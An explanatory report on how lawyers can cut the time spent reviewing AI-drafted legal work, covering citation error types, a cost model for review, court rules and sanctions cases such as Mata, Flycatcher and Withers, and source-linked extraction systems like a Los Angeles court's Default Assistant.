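# Reducing human review of AI legal work without losing quality

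## What review of AI legal work has to catch, and what it costs

Lawyers use generative AI to draft research memos, briefs, contracts and letters, to review contracts for risky terms, and to extract data such as parties, dates and notice periods from large sets of documents. It makes mistakes in all of these tasks, including some that a human drafter would rarely make, such as a complete and correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist. A lawyer therefore has to check the output before relying on it, and rereading all of it against the sources can take as much time as the system saved. Lawyers can reduce this checking in three main ways: opening the source passage attached to each statement, sending only results marked as uncertain to a person, and making the system stop for a person's decision at chosen points in a longer task. How much each method can reduce review depends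 on which errors it misses and how much harm those errors cause.

AI is already common in legal offices. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals who use generative AI rose from 14% to 26% within a year, and organisation-wide use then reached roughly 40% in 2026. In another survey it cites, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who replied use at least one AI tool. Many legal platforms also combine drafting with research, so a lawyer can ask for a brief and receive one with the authorities already in place (*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, 2026). The lawyer then starts reviewing the draft without having read the cases, which they would have read if they had researched the brief by hand.

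The first reviewer is usually the lawyer who will sign the document, or an associate or clerk who works for that lawyer. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that when these reviewers do not check, the work falls to opposing counsel, the judge's clerks and the judge. People who represent themselves must check their own work without the commercial databases that lawyers use. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana personal injury case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion. The lawyer had used the chatbot Claude to write the draft. He asked it to correct the errors and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the earlier decisions or misrepresented them. He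 fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

### The kinds of error

Liu and colleagues at Princeton University identified five kinds of citation error in real court filings. An AI system can also get the facts of the matter wrong or leave out something the document needed.

| Kind of error | Example | What the reviewer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A plaintiff without a lawyer cites "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | A case database |
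| Mismatched case name | A lawyer cites *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | The entry under that number |
| Wrong pinpoint | The brief points to page 511; the passage is on page 514 | The page |
| Misquotation | The brief has "resides within those exclusions"; the court wrote "falls within those carve-outs" | The wording of the decision |
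| Unsupported citation | A lawyer cites *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact content of a defamatory statement; the case is real and has no such rule | The reasoning of the decision |
| Factual error | A table of contract terms gives a notice period of 60 days; the contract says 30 | The contract or exhibit |
| Omission | A brief leaves out the appeal decision that controls the question | Nothing in the document |

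Liu and colleagues planted the wrong page number and the altered quotation in real appellate briefs to test software. The factual error and the omission are invented for illustration, and the other three examples come from court filings.

One document can have several of these faults at once. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that courts still cite most readily on AI errors in filings, two lawyers filed research done by ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented cases and one false quotation in that matter. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Comparing a draft with the record is useful only if the reviewer gets the record from somewhere other than the system that wrote the draft.

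A fabricated citation is the easiest of these errors to expose because a search for the case fails. An unsupported citation is much harder to expose because the case is real. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that such a case will pass a search in KeyCite (a tool lawyers use to check that a case is still good law), and that a quick skim may even confirm that it deals with a related area. The reviewer has to read the decision and understand the point for which the brief cites it. Even a source that agrees with the brief can be too weak to establish the point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), for example, lists a blog post, a dissent and a controlling statute as sources that warrant quite different claims.

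These harder errors may be becoming more common. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If so, confirming that each case exists is the easier part of the review and won't catch these errors.

### Errors on the page and omissions

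Every error in the table except the omission leaves a citation, quotation or figure in the output that the reviewer can compare with the decision or contract. This may be slow, but the reviewer can finish it. Williams calls these errors of commission. In an error of omission, nothing in the output points to what is missing. According to Williams, no review of the output can find such an error, even in principle. The lawyer would have to redo the research that the AI system was supposed to take over.

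A specialist who knows the leading cases will notice when one is missing. A New York judge whom Williams cites evidently noticed such omissions, since the judge named the neglect of controlling decisions by the state's Appellate Division as a major problem in AI-generated filings. But noticing an omission this way depends on what the reviewer already knows, and a lawyer working in an unfamiliar field lacks that knowledge. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial of AI research tools by the New Jersey public defender's office, which listed incomplete output as a failure, along with hallucination (content the AI makes up) and poor handling of legal context.

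Lawyers already check for missing items in discovery, the exchange of documents before a trial. Software sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones, and a firm can sample those marked irrelevant and count the relevant ones the software missed. A generated memo is different, as Williams points out. The system did not select it from a fixed set, so there are no rejected documents to sample.

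### Measuring a review

Take an invented research memo with 40 claims, where a claim is one checkable statement such as a fact, a quotation or a statement of law. Suppose that 5% of them, or two, are wrong. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. The false flag rate is the share of correct claims that the reviewer wrongly marks as errors. The residual error rate is the share of all claims that are still wrong after the review. The number of errors left over follows from the catch rate:

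residual errors = errors present × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a memo makes 40 claims and two are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors leaves an average of 0.2 per memo, or one in every five memos, so 0.5% of claims are still wrong after review. A reviewer who catches 80% leaves 0.4 errors per memo, or 1% of claims. If the reviewer also flags 10% of the 38 correct claims, about four get an unnecessary second look, which takes about an hour at 15 minutes each.

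The formula assumes that whoever finds an error also corrects it properly. In the Louisiana case, the clerk found errors, but this made little difference because the lawyer gave them back to the chatbot to correct.

Published error rates use two denominators, answers and claims, and a reader who confuses them will be badly misled. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), on systems that retrieve legal documents before they write, distinguishes how often answers contain a hallucination from the share of claims that are hallucinated. If each of the 40 claims in the invented memo has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 87% of such memos (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) contain at least one error.

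In live work, nobody knows how many errors the files contain, so nobody can compute the share that reviewers catch. An office can easily record the share of outputs that reviewers accept unchanged, and a New York guide for legal aid groups recommends tracking a similar measure. Williams objects that a high acceptance rate may come from a reliable tool or from a lenient reviewer. Williams also finds that research on legal AI has mostly measured how often particular tools fail at one point in time, and has not graded how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to notice them.

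### The errors that reached a court

The public sees only the residual errors that a judge noticed and wrote about. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. His database had 712 cases in December 2025, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he describes as judgment calls.

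Not every entry in the database is a sanction, and most American entries do not involve a lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a vendor of legal data, counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers in the database's download file on 12 October.

The total is a lower bound on the number of bad filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains that many hallucinations probably go unnoticed, judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings never reach the commercial databases. The total also includes few omissions, because a decision qualifies only if the AI system put something false into the filing.

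The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, although Liu and colleagues found no steady fall in made-up citations from one ChatGPT model to the next. Some of the latest drop comes from delays in adding cases to the database. It held 2,184 cases in total on 10 October, but the November figures include 2,217 from before the fourth quarter (2,334 minus 117), so at least 33 older cases were added after that date. Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. He could be right, but we can't calculate a rate from his count because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

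### The verification-value paradox

A lawyer who wants to stay out of that database has a reason to check everything, and doing so may eliminate the saving. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that this problem applies to AI in legal practice generally. AI models cannot check their statements against reality, and users cannot see how a model reached its answer. Because lawyers have overriding duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, they have to verify the output by hand. The paper concludes that any gain in efficiency is offset by a corresponding increase in the need to verify, so the net value of AI to the lawyer is often negligible.

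In a passage quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, Yuvaraj defines net value as the efficiency gain offset by the cost of manually verifying the output for accuracy, completeness and relevance. This definition is hard to dispute, and by including completeness it rightly counts the search for omissions as a cost. His claim that verification costs rise along with the gains is contestable. He calls it a hypothesis in a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, and argues that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients. Liu and colleagues offer a more concrete mechanism. Newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document than the early ones did, and they cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

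A practising lawyer responded to Yuvaraj in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw. The lawyer's main complaint is that Yuvaraj's paper contains no new measurements, such as studies of practitioners or timings of lawyers at work. The lawyer also argues that the time saved differs by task. Lawyers adopt AI for the parts of a file where it helps, and a bad result in legal research does not settle whether it helps with the rest. The lawyer adds that lawyers already verify memos from juniors and drafts from partners, and that editing a draft of perhaps 60% quality is faster than starting from a blank page. Lawyers also make plenty of mistakes without AI, according to the response. They copy citations from old templates and rely on headnotes, the short summaries printed above a decision, without reading the decision.

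The complaint about evidence is fair, but the 60% draft is not a measurement either. A reader's comment below the article points out that textbooks and citation indexes lead to real cases, whereas a lawyer with a made-up citation can spend a long time finding out that the case does not exist. The article does not answer this point. The reader also says that lawyers have to check for what AI leaves out as much as for what it puts in.

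The two sides are also partly discussing different kinds of work. The commenter reads Yuvaraj as concerned mainly with research, while much of the Slaw article is about drafting and lawyers who never go to court. Even a Law Journal Newsletters article (2026) broadly sympathetic to the paradox describes verification as a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work.

### A cost equation

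Both positions fit into one equation:

time saved = time by hand − time to produce with AI − review time − expected cost of missed errors

The last term is the number of errors that review misses, multiplied by the average number of hours lost to each one. Yuvaraj hypothesizes that review time and missed errors together use up all the time saved by faster drafting. The Slaw view is that the result depends on the task.

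For the earlier invented memo with 40 claims and two errors, a full reread takes 6 hours and catches 90% of the errors, leaving 0.2 on average. A targeted check takes 2 hours and catches 80%, leaving 0.4. The full reread therefore removes 0.2 more errors in 4 more hours, which is worthwhile only if missing an error is worse than spending another 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 hours on review.

Twenty hours is plainly a lot for a wrong page number in an internal memo. An error in a brief can lead to sanctions, malpractice exposure and lost reputation, which *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) lists as the reasons lawyers still check at all. Vaquill AI puts the median fine at $3,000 among American lawyers' entries with a dollar figure, which is only 10 hours at an assumed $300 an hour. But most of the damage from a bad brief comes from other consequences. A lawyer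 can lose the motion or the client, and the other side loses time looking for cases that do not exist. Some errors do no harm because nobody relies on them. An average over such different errors is of limited use, and a firm would do better to set separate figures for, say, quotations in a filed brief and dates in an internal chronology.

The equation also shows when Yuvaraj's conclusion holds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the memo takes 10 hours by hand and 1 hour with AI. The table gives the hours saved, first if a lawyer working by hand makes no errors, then if hand work also leaves 0.2 errors per memo.

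| Cost of a missed error | Full reread, hand work perfect | Targeted check, hand work perfect | Full reread, hand work leaves 0.2 errors | Targeted check, hand work leaves 0.2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 hours | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 hours | −7 | −13 | 3 | −3 |

If lawyers make no errors working by hand, using AI is not worthwhile when the stakes are high under either kind of review, and Yuvaraj is right about the work he cares about. If they leave as many errors as a full reread of AI work does, using AI with a full reread saves 3 hours no matter how much an error costs. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often lawyers err on their own, which neither Yuvaraj nor the Slaw article reports.

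The break-even point equals the extra hours of review divided by the product of the number of errors present and the difference in catch rates. If only 1% of the claims are wrong instead of 5%, the memo contains 0.4 errors and the extra 4 hours remove 0.04 errors on average, so a missed error would have to do harm equal to 100 hours of work to justify the full reread. Better drafts therefore make light review easier to defend, as long as the harm from each error stays the same.

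Omissions, however, strengthen the case for rereading the whole memo. Suppose that half of the memos also lack a controlling case, and that a specialist finds 40% of these gaps by rereading the whole memo but none by checking only the claims on the page. The full reread then removes another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 errors per memo, and the break-even point drops from 20 hours to 10. A catch rate that covers only the claims on the page would miss this difference and make the targeted check look safer than it is.

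## What the rules let a lawyer leave unchecked

The cost equation lets a firm trade hours of review against missed errors, but professional rules and court decisions limit that trade. A lawyer who files a brief has to read the cases it cites, even if a cheaper check would be worthwhile on average. The rules leave far more to the lawyer's judgment for work that never reaches a court.

### The ABA's sliding scale

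The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI (GAI) in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which are binding only where a state has adopted its own version. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand what a tool can and cannot do, and they should check its output. How much they should check depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task that it performs", as quoted by Williams.

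Lawyers may check less if the tool is specific to legal practice or performs a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if their experience with it gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who wants AI to summarize many long contracts tests it on a smaller set and finds the summaries accurate. That lawyer may not need to go through all the contracts by hand.

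This is fairly official permission to reduce review, and it has critics. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that lawyers should never check legal research less because of past experience with a tool. Vendors keep changing their models, so last week's results may not hold today, and the ABA itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target". The opinion also cites a Stanford study in which AI systems from leading legal research companies hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

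The objection is convincing for case law. Experience is also a weak test because rare errors easily go unnoticed. If a tool made up 1% of its citations, a lawyer who looked up 50 of them would have about a 61% chance of finding no made-up ones (0.99⁵⁰). The experience may also be with a different task. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and then asks it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones.

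For contracts, according to the article, a test on a subset of the documents can support a first pass through them, provided the test is recent and uses the same tool, workflow and documents as the real job. The lawyer should also consider how much harm a missed clause would do. The article's criticism that the ABA's example leaves out all of these conditions is fair.

### New York's Part 161

New York's rule on AI in court papers, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. Under its main text, in the New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from preparing papers with AI or make them disclose its use, because the same duties apply to every paper however it was written.

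The duty to check is in an appendix, as a model rule that each court may adopt or ignore. Where a court adopts it, anyone who uses AI for a paper must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no made-up cases, statutes or other material. The signature certifies that this review took place, and the court can impose sanctions if it did not.

The New York Unified Court System's notice to lawyers, *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), presents the review duty as if it applied everywhere. The difference probably matters little in practice, because a signature on any New York court paper already certifies that the paper contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument. According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, the advisory committee behind the proposal likewise wrote that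 the proposal created no new duty and only extended the existing one to AI.

The review that the model rule describes covers fabricated material but not unsupported citations or omissions, which is narrower than a careful lawyer would want. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules*, in California, go further. They require anyone who uses generative AI to review the material for completeness as well as accuracy, which seems to cover omissions.

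According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a standing order by Judge Broderick requires a party to certify that someone independently verified the portions that AI drafted, but requires no certificate if the party used AI only for research. This exemption is odd because research is an obvious way for made-up cases to get into a brief. The general duties of a lawyer who signs the brief still apply.

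### England and New South Wales

In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales ruled on *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which it heard together. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in their professional work. A lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research has the same duty. In *Al-Haroun*, the solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The duty covers advice to clients as well as litigation, whereas Part 161 covers only court papers.

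The Supreme Court of New South Wales in Australia set a stricter procedure in its practice note SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025. Authors who use generative AI to prepare written submissions must verify, in the document itself, that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. They may not rely solely on a generative AI tool for this verification.

### The duty to read the cases

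In US federal courts, the main duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, said that lawyers must at a minimum "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. On this wording, it is not enough to find each case in a database or to read a sample of the cases in the brief.

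In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied *Park* in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* to Steven Feldman, a lawyer who had left the checking to software. Feldman said he had found cases through Google and then put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through the research platform vLex, used a cite checker called Paxton AI, and ran the brief through AI once more. He never cite-checked it himself, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

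Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe this, largely because his account was incoherent. She held that even on his own account, he had violated Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them (National Law Review, 2026). Feldman had also looked at how other decisions described a case. Failla accepted that as part of good research, but not as a substitute for reading the case itself.

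Feldman made the same kind of error again while the court was considering sanctions. In a dispute about New York consumer law, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited a *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, and no case matched the citation. He said he had checked the citations for accuracy but had not reviewed the substance of the cases. In his defense, he pointed to a real case with a similar name, but it concerned federal credit reporting law and did not mention the New York statute.

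Failla struck the client's papers and entered default judgment against it because of its lawyer's false citations. In October 2026 she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had uncovered and reported the citations. The median fine of $3,000 therefore seems a poor guide to the harm an error in a brief can do. But this case is extreme, because Feldman submitted false citations in three filings and continued after clear warnings.

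A written policy does not protect a lawyer who ignores it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides in a dispute over legal fees had cited invented cases, four in the city's papers and two in the plaintiff's. The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to independently verify the output of its research software, but she had not done so. Judge Sharion Aycock called this "particularly egregious" and counted the breach of the policy towards a finding of bad faith. A firm may therefore leave its lawyers worse off if its policy requires checks that it does not expect anyone to perform.

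The same partner's case shows how broadly the ABA's test can be read. Her software was specific to legal research, and her firm had used it for about three months when the court raised the problem. But she first told the court that the designer had built it for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. She then contradicted herself by saying it covered the region.

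Aycock fined the partner $3,500 and the plaintiff's lead lawyer $2,500, and barred both from her district for two years. She also disqualified the two local lawyers who had signed the papers without checking them, and fined them $1,000 each. Neither had known that a colleague was using AI. Quoting an earlier decision, she wrote that the duty cannot be "outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel". Taken literally, this means that two lawyers who sign one brief must both check it, and few estimates of time saved are likely to include the time the second check takes.

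Other judges may be more lenient with the second signatory. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

### False citations in an opponent's brief

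Lawyers may also have to check what the other side files. In *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal that the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, a lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. The lawyer first denied using AI, then explained that the passage came from another brief. The court only admonished the lawyer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). The errors were unintentional, the lawyer was contrite, and the false cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed.

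In *Withers*, the Texas partner stressed that her statements of law were correct. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for this, adopting another court's description of it as a "stroke of pure luck". So a lawyer cannot count on leniency just because her statements of law turn out to be right.

The Seventh Circuit also noted that opposing counsel had failed to catch the errors, which gave the judges pause, "albeit to a lesser degree". The law firm Greenberg Traurig does not read this as creating a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief, but EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) says the law may be moving towards one. A member of the ABA's ethics committee told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be a slippery slope, but warned that a disappointed court might deny them the relief they want.

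Failla awarded fees for the time spent investigating an opponent's faulty citations, reasoning that courts depend on lawyers to report them. The award gives lawyers a financial reason to look up every case in an opponent's brief, which is now a sensible minimum, although no rule described here requires it. Lawyers also can't safely assume that later cases will end as mildly as *Dec*. *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that by early June the same court had fined another lawyer $5,000 over two briefs with fabricated quotations and citations. On 3 June the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

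### Williams on process and evidence

None of these rules includes an error rate for a given tool on a given task. Williams studied New York's court rules, ethics guidance and training materials, and argues that legal institutions prescribe process because they lack this evidence. The institutions call for training, written policies, pilot tests, specialists and human review. An institution can look diligent by documenting all of these. But the results of one office's pilot stay private and soon go out of date, and specialists have no settled body of knowledge to consult.

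Williams uses *Withers* as an example because the Texas firm's policy required lawyers to verify but didn't specify how much. The case is weak support for that point because the partner did no checking at all, rather than misjudging how much her tool needed. Looking up four cases would have exposed the problem. *Withers* is better evidence against training as a safeguard, since most of the professional courses the partner took in 2025 had covered AI. Aycock ordered a course only for the plaintiff's lead lawyer, who had not taken one, although the partner had made the same mistake.

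Williams finds good evidence in one area, the software that sorts documents in discovery. Courts have accepted this software for more than a decade. People can label a sample of the documents at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so a measured error rate shows whether the software meets it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a brief, where one fabricated case is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents in discovery.

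Where checking is expensive, Williams gives a lawyer five options:

- decline the task
- do the task without the tool
- split the task up, and use the tool only for parts where its reliability is known and the output is easy to verify
- use the tool and verify everything, even if that means redoing the work
- use the tool, verify what is verifiable, accept the remaining risk and sign

Williams acknowledges that some of these may still leave the lawyer liable. A lawyer cannot rely on the tool without any review.

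Splitting up the task is the most useful of these for a lawyer who wants to save time on a brief. AI could suggest a structure and tighten the prose while the lawyer finds and reads the cases. Partial verification is more limited in a brief than the list suggests. After *Park*, a lawyer must read every cited case, so any remaining risk has to be of another kind, such as the research missing a case.

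### Whether a signature is enough

There is a good argument that the duty attached to a signature works without any error rates, because a lawyer can look up a citation without knowing how often a tool invents cases. In a decision on Justia, a court considered a brief with nonexistent citations that a lawyer had filed at 11 p.m. on the day it was due. The judge observed that the lawyer could have checked the citations in Lexis, a legal database he subscribed to, in only a few minutes. Williams also accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate software support.

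This argument works for made-up cases, because the search gives a definite answer whatever the tool's error rate, but it does not show that lawyers will do the search. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in *Withers* apologized to the court in January 2026. In March she filed, in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, two documents that cited nonexistent authorities.

The argument is much weaker for work other than citations. Suppose a lawyer has AI summaries of 2,000 contracts. A few minutes of searching will not show which summaries are wrong, and the duty to sign does not specify whether the lawyer should read 50 of the contracts or 500. Under Opinion 512, the lawyer needs a reasonable basis for relying on the tool, and probably only a measurement of how it performs on similar contracts could provide one. Williams's missing evidence therefore matters most where the rules allow sampling, and least for citations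 in a court filing.

The court decisions do not settle how much checking is enough in those other situations, because *Flycatcher*, *Withers* and *Dec* all involved lawyers who had not verified their citations. A lawyer who read every case and misunderstood one would be in a stronger position, but how much stronger depends on the court. Judge Failla had to find subjective bad faith before she could impose sanctions on her own initiative. Judge Aycock applied Rule 11's objective test of reasonableness, under which good faith alone is no defence.

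In the table below, "rule" means a court rule or decision, which applies only in the courts it covers. "ABA" means the advisory guidance in Opinion 512. "Inference" means a conclusion from these sources that no rule states directly.

| Type of work | What a lawyer must read in person | What a lawyer may sample | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Every authority cited (rule: *Park*). Every quotation, against the original (inference) | No citations or quotations (inference) | How far to search for missing authorities (inference; Santa Clara's rule requires a review for completeness) |
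| Advice to a client | Authorities from AI research, checked against an authoritative source (rule in England and Wales: *Ayinde*; inference in the US) | Background material that the advice does not depend on (inference) | The amount of checking, according to the tool and the task (ABA) |
| Internal memo | Any authority that later goes into a filing or advice (inference) | Suggestions and ideas that the lawyer will research separately (inference from the ABA's lighter standard for generating ideas) | How much harm an error would do before someone else checks it (inference) |
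| Bulk document review | Documents that a filing or advice quotes or depends on (inference) | Contract summaries, after an accurate test on a subset (ABA). Documents that software sorted in discovery (rule: court decisions accepting the method) | The size and make-up of the sample, and which documents are too important to sample (inference) |

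## Checking claims against linked source passages

A linked passage is the exact source text attached to a claim, which a reviewer can open and compare with the claim. Much of the time spent checking a claim against a long file goes into finding the right page, and a linked passage removes that search. The reviewer still has to read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim, so linking saves the most time on facts scattered through long documents. It saves less on a case cited in a brief, because *Park* requires the filing lawyer to read the case anyway.

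### How systems attach passages

Some systems generate an answer and its citation markers in one pass, usually from documents already retrieved by a search. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes this as efficient because it needs no second stage. But the model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of the text, so it can invent them, as *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) points out.

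Other systems add citations after the model has written its answer, using a second step that looks for text to support each sentence. The links lead to real sources because this step can only choose from existing texts. But the model may have written a sentence that no source supports, and the second step may link it to a passage that only nearly matches.

A system can also extract the evidence first. It picks out quotations before it writes anything, and then writes only from those quotations.

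*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) surveys methods that draw on outside text. In 58% of them, the system retrieves the text before writing, and in 18% it searches for support afterwards.

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) compared several of these designs on 480 general questions, such as web searches and requests for medical advice. They paid 31 online workers to check the citations. A citation failed if its source supported none of the claims in the sentence.

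| How the system produced the answer | Failed citations in the sample | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joined direct quotations together | 3 of 1,383 | Quotation out of context |
| Chose quotations first, then reworded and shortened them | 23 of 998 | Source less specific than the sentence |
| GPT-4 wrote first, and a Google service searched for sources afterwards | 34 of 193 | Same keywords, but no support |
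| Google Gemini with its double-check feature | 28 of 244 | Same keywords, but no support |

Extracting first did far better, but the comparison exaggerates how much the order of the steps helps. The GPT-4 system in the third row answered from memory, so some of its failures come from not having the sources. All of these models are also from 2024 or earlier.

Workers in the study took over 40% longer to check a sentence when the quotations were reworded, and about three times as long to check sentences from the GPT-4 system as quoted ones. But people rated the reworded answers as more useful, so a system that is quicker to check may be less pleasant to read. Worledge and colleagues suggest quotations for lawyers, as long as the lawyers make the arguments themselves. That seems right for chronologies and tables of contract terms, which don't need smooth prose.

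Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterwards. They recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses and citing while writing where precision is critical, as in strict claim verification. Legal work is high-stakes and also needs precision, so this advice does not settle which method a lawyer should choose. They also found that search quality mattered most under either method, so a firm choosing a product should probably ask which documents the search covers before asking when the system adds citations.

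### The Default Assistant

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts evidence first. A Stanford team built it with judges and attorneys of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court can enter a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, and only 6% of defendants in that court's debt collection cases respond. The plaintiffs in the study were debt buyers, companies that buy overdue debts and sue to collect them.

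The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. A research attorney has about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, for example because the plaintiff had sued too late. Inconsistencies in 10% should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

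This audit gives one figure for how often people err without AI, although it comes from a court where reviewers are unusually rushed. The cost equation is least favorable to AI when hand review is error-free, which review at four minutes a case clearly is not.

The Default Assistant breaks each legal requirement into smaller questions and takes these steps for each one:

1. **Scan.** Software converts the PDF files into text and keeps the layout of tables and headings.
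2. **Retrieve pages.** The system stores the file page by page and searches for the 4 or 10 pages closest in meaning to the question.
3. **Extract quotes.** A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the sentences and tables that it needs to answer the question.
4. **Relocate each quote.** A program looks for each extract in the scanned text. It ignores spacing, tolerates small differences in wording, and finds tables by their values. It then replaces the model's copy with text taken directly from the file.
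5. **Discard what it cannot find.** Any quote or table without a match goes no further.
6. **Write the recommendation.** The model receives only the surviving extracts. It answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, with a citation to each extract that it uses.

A case that fails any of the smaller questions fails the whole requirement. The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotes, and can open the original page with the quote highlighted.

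Steps 4 and 5 do most to prevent fabricated quotations. They use ordinary text matching, so they don't rely on a second AI system to check the first. But if the scanner misreads a line badly enough, the program may discard a real quote, and the recommendation will then leave out good evidence.

The other steps can still fail in ways that text matching cannot detect. The search may miss the relevant page, although this rarely happened in the 20 cases the team used for development. The model may also draw the wrong conclusion from genuine quotes.

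### Checking one claim

Before checking a sentence against its linked passage, the reviewer should split it if it makes several claims, because the passage may support only one of them. Software can help with the splitting. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) found that one checker was good at separating claims but weak at recognising contradicted ones. The reviewer should then follow five steps for each claim rather than only glance at the highlighted line.

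1. **Open the passage in the original document.** A copy displayed beside the answer is not enough unless the reviewer knows that it came from the file. In *Mata*, ChatGPT had written the copies of the opinions too.
2. **Read around it.** This includes the text before and after the passage, its heading and any defined terms. In a court decision, the reviewer also checks whether the words are the court's own, a dissenting judge's or a summary of one side's argument.
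3. **Compare it with the claim.** A useful test, which the 2024 citation study taught its workers, is to put "according to this source" in front of the claim and ask whether the sentence is true. Names, dates, amounts and words such as "only" or "must" deserve a separate look.
4. **Look for contrary evidence.** The reviewer checks places that could change the answer, such as amendments, later letters, other exhibits or later decisions.
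5. **Record a decision.** The record gives the page, the reviewer's name and the result: supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted. If the claim is wrong, the reviewer corrects it from the source, not by asking the chatbot.

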